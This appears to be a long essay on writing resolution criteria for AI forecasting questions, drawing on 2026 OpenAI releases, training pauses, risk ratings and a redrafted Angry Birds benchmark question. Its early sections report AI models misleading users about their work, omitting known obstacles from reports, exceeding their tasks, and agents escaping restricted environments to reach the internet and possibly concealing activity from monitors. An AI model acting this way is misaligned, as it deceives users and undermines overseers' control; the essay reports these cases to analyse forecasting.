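An ability criterion might have asked, "Will OpenAI have a model by 31 October that handles long professional tasks better than GPT-6 Astra?" Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model* describes GPT-6.1 as a better writer that could do complex jobs on its own and was less prone to "model laziness". This suggests "yes", but neither report gives a test score, and a careful judge would want more than a few favourable descriptions. A shelved model is evidence of ability only to the extent that someone reports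 its test results.

OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes misled users about what it had done and sometimes went beyond its task without checking with them. These faults made the model too risky to release, but they don't suggest that it was a great leap forward. If the ability in question is completing a project as instructed and reporting honestly on it, they are evidence against the ability. The "no" was therefore partly a technical result, because OpenAI had no version of the model that met its own standard.

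After a short delay, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). According to OpenAI's figures in ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6.2 Astra」発表 表計算やスライドに強いシゴデキAI*, it scored 5.2 points more than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost per task. A question asking whether OpenAI would release any successor to GPT-6 Astra by the end of November would have resolved "yes", although GPT-6.1 Astra never came out. A question about "GPT-6.1" without the word "Astra" would have caused a dispute, because OpenAI also sold a cheaper model called GPT-6.1 Sol.

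It is hard to say how much the new model improved on the problem that had stopped the old one. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Without a comparable figure for GPT-6.1, outsiders can't tell whether the model improved or the standard changed.

### Two pauses in training

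Shelving a finished model doesn't change what a lab can do, but pausing training can delay new abilities. OpenAI paused training twice. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, it stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts) for two weeks. This pause applied to the latest models intended for deployment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI also put its largest planned runs on hold, and they had not resumed by 18 August, although smaller-scale training continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

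Before these events, someone might have asked, "Will OpenAI pause training of its frontier models for at least two weeks by the end of August?" Most judges would say "yes", but a judge who read the question as requiring a pause in all such training would say "no". A question about ability with nearly the same deadline, "Will OpenAI have a model that meets its Critical threshold for cybersecurity by 1 September?", would have resolved "yes" despite the pause.

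The second pause followed an incident in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. A forecaster could have asked, "Will OpenAI resume training its most capable models by 15 October?" OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. But the company did not announce this until 23 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The question would therefore resolve "yes" if the criterion used the date training resumed, but "no" if it required an announcement by the deadline.

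The length of the pause is just as easy to get wrong. It lasted eleven days, from 20 September to 1 October, but someone who counted up to the announcement would get 33 days. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, probably a slip for the 20th, and a judge who relied on that date would get 29 days. Both would wrongly conclude that the pause had lasted more than two weeks.

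The matching ability question is whether OpenAI could keep its agents contained during training by 15 October. In the company's own tests, agents used previously unknown software flaws to escape their restricted environments and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed what it found and barred internet access during frontier training. It reported no route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors, which is a much weaker claim than saying no route exists. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. The restart is therefore good evidence that OpenAI considered the risk acceptable, but weak evidence that it had solved the problem.

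### Cyber functions for a few testers

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but withheld some of its capabilities from most users. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed the model as Critical for cybersecurity. The company said that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began the rollout two days later and reserved the strongest cyber functions for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

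In August a forecaster might have asked, "Will OpenAI release a model that can do this by 30 September?" The answer is "no" if "release" means that any paying customer can use the ability, but "yes" if access for trusted testers is enough. Under the ability criterion ("Will such a model exist by 30 September?"), the answer is also "yes", provided the judge accepts OpenAI's assessment.

That assessment warrants some caution, since a frightening label can also advertise a product. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, promotes a 100% score on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability. But the company had slowed the release to add safety testing, and it withheld a selling point from most of its customers. Both steps went against its commercial interests, which makes the assessment more credible.

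Access remained narrow after the launch. With GPT-6.2 Astra in November, OpenAI planned to reduce refusals of cybersecurity requests only for a separately approved group called Daybreak Red. A forecast that the public would soon get the full functions would have been wrong so far, but that isn't evidence about whether the model has them. Someone who protects a hospital's computers needs to know both what the model can do and who can use it, because trusted testers are unlikely to attack the hospital, but the next developer to reach the same level may be less careful about who gets access.

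### Forecasts that assume full speed

Some forecasters separate such decisions from their view of the technology. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, makes the forecasts in its 2026 update conditional on AI progressing as fast as technically feasible. The condition makes sense in a year when leading labs have paused training and politicians are arguing about limits. Without it, a later date could mean that the forecaster expects either harder research or a deliberate slowdown.

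The condition excludes deliberate pauses, postponed training runs and laws that hold back development. It doesn't exclude failed experiments or ideas that don't work, because these are part of what is technically feasible. It is unclear whether the condition excludes ordinary business constraints, such as labs using computing power to serve customers instead of doing research, or never raising as much money as they could use. On the strictest reading it does, and no year would ever qualify. A more workable reading excludes only slowdowns that people choose for reasons of safety or politics.

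The condition also concerns how fast labs develop AI, not what they release. OpenAI could train models at full speed without releasing any of them. On the workable reading, the training pauses of 2026 breach the condition, but shelving GPT-6.1 Astra does not, unless it also slowed research.

The simplest rule is to void the forecast if the condition fails, but then a forecaster who expects slowdowns can publish early dates at little risk. The outcome can still be informative when the condition fails. If the ability arrives by the forecast date despite a slowdown, it would presumably have arrived at least as early at full speed, so the forecast was not too optimistic, though it may have been too cautious. If the ability arrives late, the judge has to work out how much of the delay the slowdown caused.

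Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do an AI researcher's work by January 2029 if labs work at full speed. Labs then work at half speed throughout 2027 and lose six months of progress, which moves her date to July 2029. If the ability arrives in March 2029, it would have arrived in September 2028 at full speed, four months before her original date. The six-month estimate is the weak point because anyone whose predicted date passes without the event has a reason to make it larger, as Simon's excuse about chess shows. The method of estimating lost time therefore has to be fixed in advance.

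The pauses of 2026 lasted 25 days in total, so even if they had stopped all of OpenAI's research, they could not by themselves explain why a forecast was wrong by two years. Indirect effects are harder to measure. OpenAI said in August that meeting stricter security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and those delays may continue after a pause ends. Forecasters can also make short-term predictions, such as how fast a benchmark score will rise in months without a pause, which people can check without having to decide what would have happened if there had been no pauses.

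People planning for the real world must then account for the chance of a slowdown. A forecaster might give the ability a 60% chance by 2030 if development continues at full speed and a 30% chance otherwise. If she thinks full speed is 40% likely, her overall forecast is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 30%, or 42%. Someone who quotes her 60% without the condition overstates her overall forecast by 18 points.

### Waiting for somebody to say it

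A question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) can be resolved by whether a particular person says it exists, which avoids a long list of tests. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligent machines, would affirm that AGI exists. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives the median probabilities.

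| Group | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI specialists among them | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

Bostrom has thought about the subject for decades and has no AI model to sell, so his judgement is a better proxy than most. But the forecast then depends on what he means by AGI, whether he chooses to speak, and how long he lives. He was born in 1973 and would be 127 in 2100, so the last column makes sense only if somebody else can take his place or if forecasters were thinking about AGI itself.

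A survey after the tournament asked about AGI more directly, defining it as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world just as profoundly. The median superforecaster gave this a 13% chance by 2070. Those who answered both the survey and the Bostrom question gave a 21% chance that he would affirm AGI by 2050. Together, these forecasts seem to make Bostrom more likely to affirm AGI by 2050 than AGI is to exist by 2070.

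Part of the explanation may be that forecasters expected Bostrom to accept a weaker system than the survey described. The groups also differed, since 78 superforecasters answered the survey question but only about 30 had forecast Bostrom's statement. Unlike the tournament, the survey offered no reward for accuracy. Hadshar also found inconsistencies within the survey. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 at least an even chance, but 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years. Whatever the explanation, anyone who quotes the Bostrom forecasts as forecasts of AGI should give the wording.

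A company's announcement of AGI is less reliable evidence, because it can help the company raise money and attract customers. It can be hard even to decide whether a company has announced AGI, as OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra shows. The company said that Astra likely marks the onset of AGI, according to Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*. Its president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era" at the end of a closed press briefing.

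Four days later, Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Saya AGI Has Arrived* (2026) promoted an article on what crypto bettors thought OpenAI would announce before 2027. If a market's question is simply "Will OpenAI announce AGI before 2027?", a judge could reasonably count Brockman's words. If the criteria require an unqualified statement by the company that it has built AGI, the judge could reject both his remark and the word "likely". If they require OpenAI's own definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", the judge has to assess the technology after all. A statement by Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, wouldn't count in any of these markets.

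Suppose, using invented figures, that someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI exists. She thinks a company would announce AGI with 90% probability if it existed and 40% if it didn't, so an announcement raises her estimate only to 20%. If she thinks Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists with 80% probability if it did and 5% if it didn't, his statement raises her estimate to 64%. Equal prices in the two markets could therefore imply very different probabilities that AGI exists.

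### OpenAI's risk levels

The AI Digest survey for 2025 used another kind of company statement. It asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk level in each of the four areas of its 2023 Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles dangerous abilities. Epoch AI reports the median forecasts and outcomes.

| Risk area | Change asked about | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
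| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Void |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |

The persuasion question became void because OpenAI removed the category from its framework in April 2025 and no longer assigned the level that the question depended on. On the other three questions, the median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to each. If the survey had counted the missing persuasion rating as a "no", the score over four questions would have improved to 0.23. Voiding the question was the right decision, because a "no" would have rewarded forecasters for a change in OpenAI's framework rather than in what models could do.

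Respondents made their largest error on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A model could reach the high level by helping an expert develop a novel threat or by giving people with basic training much better help creating a known one. Many respondents argued that novel threats would be hard to develop, and paid too little attention to the second route. They may also have overestimated OpenAI's incentive to understate the risk, but Epoch AI notes that this can't be the main reason, because the same incentive applied to the areas they forecast correctly.

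Later questions of this kind have the same weakness, because the company writes the criterion, applies it and can change it while a question is open. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework again. *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists three categories of tracked abilities in its contents: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In 2023 the "model autonomy" category covered both self-improvement and avoiding being shut down. A long-running question about model autonomy would now need a ruling on whether the narrower self-improvement category can take its place.

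The levels also can't show progress beyond the highest one. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are both rated Critical for cybersecurity, and thezvi points out that there is no fifth level to test for. Finer comparisons had to come from outside testers. The UK's AI Security Institute placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the frontier, while the security company Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra.

Even a clear classification may come later than the ability. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has deployed externally that meets its High threshold for self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. A question about the first public model at that level resolves to 17 November 2026. But an unreleased model may have reached it sooner, so a question about the first model of any kind may have an earlier date that only OpenAI knows.

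For some purposes, a company's classification of a model matters more than the model's ability. Astra's Critical rating brought stronger safeguards and limits on who could use its cyber functions, so a forecast of the rating would have helped security companies plan for what they would be able to buy. Questions about releases, pauses and risk levels are good measures of how companies behave. A regulator who wants to know whether companies hold back when their own rules require it should use these questions, because testing a model can't show that.

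## Writing and resolving criteria that track technical progress

People who want to know how AI is progressing, rather than how AI companies behave, need criteria that depend less on whether somebody tries a task, publishes a result or releases a model. Question writers can reduce this dependence in several ways, but each takes more work than checking whether an event happened, and none is enough alone.

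### Paying for an attempt

The most direct way to find out whether a task is feasible is to pay someone to try it. A sponsor sets money aside when the question opens and hires one or more teams to attempt the task before the deadline. This guarantees an attempt, and since the sponsor also arranges the test and publishes the result, a success will probably be recorded.

A prize is cheaper because the sponsor pays only for success, but it doesn't guarantee a serious attempt. The Orak Game Agent Challenge, a 2025 contest for AI agents that play video games, drew 117 teams and 685 submissions, according to AIcrowd's *Final Results & Winner Announcement*. *The 2017 AIBIRDS Competition* (Stephenson, Renz and colleagues, 2018) reports that the yearly Angry Birds contest had only ten entries in 2017, and that the organisers had to increase the contest computers' memory from 4 to 8 gigabytes to run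 one that used deep reinforcement learning. Failure in a contest that small is almost no evidence of what a leading lab could do.

A regular contest can also show roughly when machines overtook people. In a 2025 final run by the programming site AtCoder, human finalists and a specially adapted OpenAI model spent ten hours on the same optimisation problem under the same technical conditions. A human won and the model came second, according to heise online's *AI loses in coding duel*. By mid-2026 an OpenAI system had beaten every human in an AtCoder contest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*. If the two contests were comparable, the change took about a year.

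The cost depends on how sure the sponsor wants to be. If a task is feasible and each team has an independent 50% chance of success, four teams give a 94% chance that at least one succeeds. If each team has a 30% chance, it takes seven teams to get above 90%.

A failed trial shows only that the task was too hard for those teams with that budget. Running a trial may also bring the milestone forward, so forecasters need to know about it from the start. No responsible sponsor would pay a team to break into a real power grid, so a trial of a dangerous ability like this has to use a simulation, which is only a proxy for the real thing.

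### Asking a panel what was possible

If nobody attempts a task, experts can still estimate whether an attempt would have worked. The question writer names a resolution panel and lists the evidence it will use, such as results on similar tasks, partial attempts, prices, and statements from engineers who have built comparable systems. The panel judges whether a particular kind of actor could have done the task with a given budget. This judgement replaces all the steps that would otherwise have to follow feasibility before the question could resolve.

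*AI safety forecasting questions*, a list commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy, leaves many answers to a "resolution council". One question is how much computing the largest AI training run will have used by a given date, which somebody will at least know. Another is how likely a training run much larger than GPT-4's is to cause human extinction. The list notes that using a council for this question might defeat the point, because the council wouldn't necessarily know more than the forecasters.

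Feasibility panels have the same problem, but waiting reduces it. If a hobbyist does a task cheaply in 2031, a panel can be fairly sure that a leading lab could have done it in 2029. So it makes sense for a panel to answer a year or two after the deadline.

Little published evidence shows how well human panels agree about feasibility. The closest comparison comes from Bosse and colleagues, who used three AI agents to resolve their 1,499 questions about public events. The agents disagreed on 131 (about 9%), although Bosse and colleagues had already filtered out ambiguously worded questions. Even two agents with identical instructions gave different answers to 70 questions. Experts judging whether something that never happened was feasible will probably disagree more often.

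Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy. The three agents alone would not have voided any questions, because they tended to trust search results without checking whether the criterion allowed the source. A different model, which Bosse and colleagues used to settle disagreements, voided all five. Human panellists with similar backgrounds could also overlook the same problems. If five judges are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but only 80% of the time when they all make the same mistakes.

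A panel also takes a lot of expert time. Bosse and colleagues found that a careful human needed an average of 13 minutes to resolve an ordinary question. Five experts who each spend two working days on a feasibility question use 80 hours, about 370 times as long, and few questions are worth that much effort.

### Questions that count only if someone tries

A conditional question costs much less. The writer asks whether an attempt will succeed and voids the question if nobody makes one, so forecasters don't lose points because a task was unpopular. However, many questions are never scored. If people attempt a quarter of the tasks, a set of 40 questions yields about ten outcomes.

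The bigger problem is that labs choose which tasks to attempt. Suppose that 40 out of 100 tasks are feasible, and that labs attempt 80% of the feasible ones and 10% of the others. They then make 38 attempts, 32 of them at feasible tasks. If all 32 succeed, 84% of attempts succeed, although only 40% of the tasks are feasible. A forecaster who gives each task an 84% chance of success if attempted is well calibrated, but readers who take 84% as the chance that a typical task is feasible would overestimate it by more than a factor of two.

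Unreported failures distort the success rate further. If five of ten labs succeed but only one of the five failures becomes public, the recorded rate is 83% instead of 50%.

A sponsor can avoid both problems by choosing tasks randomly. For example, the sponsor could publish 20 questions, collect forecasts on all of them, then pick four at random and pay for an attempt at each. Forecasters have to take every question seriously because they don't know which ones will count. Nobody's interest in a task affects whether it gets an attempt, and the sponsor sees every failure. However, four trials give only a rough estimate: if two succeed, the 95% range for the success rate across all 20 runs from about 7% to 93%.

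The writer also has to define what counts as an attempt. Otherwise, anyone whose forecast fails can say that the attempt wasn't serious. A workable rule might require a team to register publicly before it has a result, and to spend at least $500,000 or assign three engineers for six months.

Some conditions are impossible to check. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (Sempere, 2023) gives the example of a risk that looks so high that people act to reduce it. A question about how likely disaster would have been if nobody had acted can then never resolve. Asking forecasters to assume a typical future doesn't work well either, because each will imagine a different one, as *AI safety forecasting questions* notes. An attempt is a better condition because people can usually find out whether it happened.

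### Separate questions for ability, attempt and release

A question writer can cover people's choices in separate questions rather than exclude them. One question can cover whether a task will be feasible, another whether anyone will attempt it, and a third whether a company will release a system that can do it. Resolving these separately shows which step a forecaster got wrong.

The two forecasters who gave a milestone the same 29% chance for different reasons would each score 0.08 on the occurrence question if nobody attempted it. Suppose a panel later finds that the task was feasible. The forecaster who gave feasibility a 90% chance would score 0.01 on that question, and her colleague, who gave it 50%, would score 0.25. She gave a 40% chance that anyone would attempt a feasible task and he gave 72%, so they would score 0.16 and 0.52 on that question. She judged both the technology and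 the labs better, but the occurrence question alone would not show this.

*AI safety forecasting questions* contains several questions about the time between such steps. One is how much time will pass between the first AI that could automate 65% of today's labour and an equally capable free, open-source model. Another is how long it will take to go from 15% of labour automated to 60%. A variant of the second question is about when such automation becomes possible, and the list marks it as less resolvable.

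The main weakness of separate questions is that the feasibility question still needs a trial or a panel, and a secret attempt can make the question on attempts resolve incorrectly. Forecasters also have to answer three questions instead of one, and they may give inconsistent probabilities. Nobody can release an infeasible system, so the probability of a release should never be higher than the probability of feasibility by the same date. A platform can check for this automatically.

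### Several proxies instead of one

Precise questions are easier to settle, but they often miss what people want to know. Sempere's colleague Misha Yagudin knew of at least five ways to define human-level AI for a forecast. Question writers can leave the term vague and accept that forecasters will interpret it differently, or work hard on one definition that may not capture what matters. Sempere prefers to ask several overlapping questions and combine the answers into an index, an approach he takes from a report by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American think tank.

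The Metaculus questions on general AI require one system to pass every test. With an index, a failed test only lowers the average, so the measure depends less on any single proxy and is less sensitive to a lucky success or a system tuned to one test.

But someone has to choose the weights. The Orak contest gave 0.30 each to Pokémon and StarCraft II and 0.15 each to Super Mario and the number puzzle 2048. A system with perfect scores in the first two games and zero in the others would get two thirds of the possible total. The published weights also add up to only 0.90, which a question writer would have to clear up before setting a threshold. An average of published scores will be too high if labs leave out their weak results. An index also takes more work to maintain, and Sempere warns that forecasters can find a bundle of very similar questions dull.

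The writer still has to decide which proxies to include. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find informative ones. They interviewed 21 experts and three highly skilled forecasters about which events would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their view.

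A question is informative in this sense if its answer is likely to change a forecaster's estimate by a lot. Suppose she gives some outcome a 10% chance, and one question asks about an event that would raise her estimate to 60% but has only a 1% chance of happening. She should expect the answer to move her estimate by about one percentage point on average. A second question asks about an event that has a 50% chance of happening and would raise her estimate to 15% if it happened and lower it to 5% if it didn't. Either answer would move her estimate by five points, so the second question is better.

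Among questions that would resolve in 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times more informative than the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. One of the interview questions, about whether pathogens capable of causing extinction would be feasible, scored 1.4% of the highest possible value, compared with 0.3% for a popular question about a bet on the Turing test. This suggests that a feasibility question can be informative enough to justify the effort of judging it.

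But only eight people did the rating, and their predictions of how they would change their minds may differ from how they actually will. Platforms also don't choose questions for how informative they are about extinction. McCaslin and colleagues list the labour required as a main drawback and suggest shorter interviews that each produce only one or two questions.

### Rules for foreseeable problems

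Many disputes about AI milestones are predictable, and the writer can settle them in advance. The criterion should state which harness counts, how much a run may cost and at whose prices, and how many tries a system gets.

Tests can also be faulty. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts who re-graded leading physics benchmarks found broken evaluations and scores already close to the maximum. If a model scores 78% on a benchmark and a later correction raises the score to 92%, a question about reaching 90% has two defensible answers. The question writer could accept corrections for twelve months after the deadline and ignore later ones. The criterion should also name a replacement test in case the maintainers withdraw the original, or state that withdrawal voids the question.

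Unpublished results are harder to handle. A lab could give a sealed, dated report to an outside auditor before the deadline, and the result would count if the lab made it public within a year. Labs might agree to this for an important ability such as hacking, but few would do it for playing a video game.

Detailed rules take time to write, and they can create new problems. Sempere points out that a list of today's leading labs may leave out a newcomer. He therefore defined a leading lab as one that has, within the last two years, done a training run within a factor of 100 of the largest at the time. He worried that the data needed to apply this definition might not exist in future, and Costa's audit found no such data for most closed systems.

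### The case against feasibility verdicts

Levermore noted after his own scoring exercise that it would be easier to assess forecasts of what has happened than of what is feasible. This is a serious objection to feasibility criteria, because people can check an event against public records but can only give an opinion on the feasibility of something that may never have happened. A sympathetic panel could count any failed forecast as correct by deciding that the task was possible but nobody tried, which was Simon's excuse for his chess prediction.

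The contrast is less sharp in practice, because deciding what happened also takes judgement, as the disputes over Levermore's own verdicts showed. But those disputes were about real systems that other people could examine, and a feasibility panel often has no such system to examine.

Several safeguards make such a rescue harder. Before forecasting starts, the question writer can specify which kinds of evidence will count. For example, the rules might require evidence of at least one working system on a closely related task before a panel can give a probability above 50%. The judges should have no stake in the answer and should not have forecast on the question themselves, and they shouldn't see anyone's forecast before they decide.

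A panel should also publish a probability instead of a verdict. If a forecaster said p and the panel believes there is a probability q that the task was feasible, her expected Brier score is

q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term is the same for everyone, so the best forecast is the one closest to the panel's probability. Suppose the panel settles on 60%. A forecast of 90% then scores 0.33, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25. If the panel had rounded its 60% up to "feasible", the scores would have been 0.01 and 0.25. The 90% forecast would have received a nearly perfect score because of a judgement the panel itself thought had a 40% chance of being wrong.

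The criterion also needs a default for questions with too little evidence to judge. Resolving them as "no" puts the burden of proof on forecasters who predicted an ability, but penalises them for a lack of data. Voiding them is fairer to those forecasters, but rewards predictions about obscure tasks that nobody will ever examine. Voiding seems better if the organisers also report how many questions each forecaster had voided and publish the ordinary occurrence score next to the feasibility score. Forecasters then can't use the panel to hide that a predicted event never happened.

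These safeguards don't create evidence, and panels are most needed for the tasks they know least about, which are those nobody has tried. Experts in a field may share its optimism even if they have no stake in a particular forecast. The only real check on a panel is to fund attempts at a small random sample of the tasks it has judged. If a panel gives each of ten tasks an 80% chance of success and well-funded attempts succeed at only three, people should stop trusting its estimates.

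### Rewriting the Angry Birds question

AI Impacts' task of playing new Angry Birds levels better than the best humans is an incomplete criterion because it doesn't specify who the best humans are, how many levels they play, or by how much the machine must win.

Stephenson and colleagues report that in the match between humans and machines at the 2017 competition, 45 conference visitors and the four best programs each had ten minutes to play four new levels. The best visitor scored 178,290 points and the best program 73,540, and 44 of the visitors beat every program. The programs clearly lost, but a close result would have settled little, because the visitors weren't the best players in the world and four levels are too few to separate luck from skill. Even in the main contest, which had eight levels a round, the program that scored highest in the qualifying round was eliminated in the next.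 Stephenson and colleagues thought that swapping the levels of the last two rounds might have changed the winner.

The original game's code isn't public. *Phy-Q as a Measure for Physical Reasoning Intelligence* (Xue, Pinto and colleagues, 2021) uses a research clone in which programs can train at up to 50 times normal speed. The paper sorts the clone's puzzles into 15 physical scenarios, such as rolling an object into a target or clearing a path to it. A test based on this clone wouldn't depend on the game's publisher.

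In the draft below, all numbers and dates are proposals.

| Element | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Question | Could the actor, starting on 1 January 2029, build a system by 31 December 2029 that passes the test? |
| Actor | Four experienced machine learning engineers who can use any AI model on sale |
| Budget | $1 million, including wages and computing |
| Levels | 100 new levels for the research clone, half from human designers and half from a level generator, covering all 15 scenarios and secret until the test |
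| Human comparison | The three best players from an open contest with at least 50 entrants, $20,000 in prizes and different levels, after ten hours of practice on the clone |
| Time per level | Three minutes for people and machines, with as many tries as fit |
| Permitted tools | Any software or training before the test. During it, screenshots and a monitored connection to a remote model, but no other internet access, hidden game data or human help |
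| Number of trials | One for each team, in January 2030, with no changes to the system once it starts |
| Pass mark | A higher score than each of the three players on at least 60 of the 100 levels, with ties counting for the human |
| Who runs it | A university group with no entry of its own, for $150,000 that the sponsor sets aside when the question opens |
| If nobody volunteers | If no team has registered by 1 October 2028, the sponsor hires two |
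| Outcome | "Yes" if a team passes within the budget. "No" if at least two teams spend most of the budget and none wins more than 40 levels against the strongest player. Anything else goes to the panel |
| Fallback | Five independent judges publish their probabilities in January 2032, and the median is the result |
| Default | Void if fewer than four judges answer or their probabilities differ by more than 40 points |

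This draft specifies a weaker team than the "best resourced labs" in AI Impacts' definition, so the answer could be "no" under the draft and "yes" under the original. The advantage is that a sponsor can hire such a team. The draft allows a monitored internet connection because the 2017 organisers' ban on internet access would today exclude any model that runs only on its developer's computers. The organisers also reset levels by hand when a program got stuck, but the draft rules this out by banning human help.

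If the levels are independent, a system exactly as good as the strongest player will win 60 or more by luck about 3% of the time. If three such systems enter, at least one will pass about 8% of the time. A system that would win 65% of levels in the long run reaches 60 against that player almost nine times out of ten, but one that would win 55% does so less than one time in five. Under the draft, a system only slightly better than the best human will therefore often fail. Lowering the pass mark would let more systems pass by luck. Adding levels would reduce both kinds of error but tire the players, who already need five hours.

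### Four test cases

Suppose first that nobody attempts the task, because no lab is interested and the sponsor has gone bankrupt. The panel has to decide from other evidence, and its median probability is 80%. Someone who had forecast 90% scores 0.17, compared with 0.81 if the question had been about occurrence. Someone who had forecast 20% scores 0.52 instead of 0.04. This reverses the ranking of the two forecasters, which now depends entirely on the panel. The draft is weakest here, so the sponsor should pay the money into a protected account at the start.

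A specialised program might win instead, after training on millions of levels from the clone. If it stays within the budget, the question still resolves "yes", because AI Impacts asked only about Angry Birds. The secret levels guard against memorisation, which was a problem in 2017, when the deep learning entry nearly matched the organisers' simple example program on levels it could practise but scored zero on the new ones. Anyone interested in physical reasoning in general should add a question that applies the same test to a system that has never trained on this game.

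A near miss by a general-purpose model is harder to judge. In *DeepPHY*, Xu, Bu and colleagues (2025) tested such models on 34 Angry Birds levels. The best model solved 41%, compared with 65% for non-experts. Those models are well over a year old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. Suppose in January 2030 a newer model, with a harness that one engineer wrote in a week, wins 56 levels against the strongest player. The model would fail the test, but the question would go to the panel because the score is above 40.

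The judges would probably think it very likely that four engineers with a year and $1 million could have gained the other four levels. They should have to name the improvement they expect and point to a similar one that worked elsewhere, or every near miss will resolve as "yes". A score of 56 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a system only as good as the player would score at least that high about 14% of the time.

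Finally, the yearly Angry Birds competition might close or refuse entries from companies. A question that relied on its official results could never resolve "yes" after that, however good the programs became. Under the draft, the university group runs its own test, so the question doesn't depend on the competition. The group needs a working copy of the clone, and the sponsor should archive one when the question opens in case later software can't run it.

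### A checklist for question writers

- Decide whether readers need to know what is possible, what people will try or what will happen, and ask separate questions if they need more than one.
- Name the actor, budget and time limit, and say when the time starts.
- Define a serious attempt, and set money aside for one if the answer matters enough.
- Specify the harness, permitted tools, human help and number of tries.
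- Use new test items, and enough of them that luck is unlikely to decide the result.
- Say who the human competitors are and give them the same conditions.
- Choose independent judges and their evidence before forecasting starts, and have them publish probabilities.
- Write down what happens if the test breaks, the host withdraws, a result stays secret or the evidence is thin.
- Try the draft on awkward cases before anyone makes a forecast.
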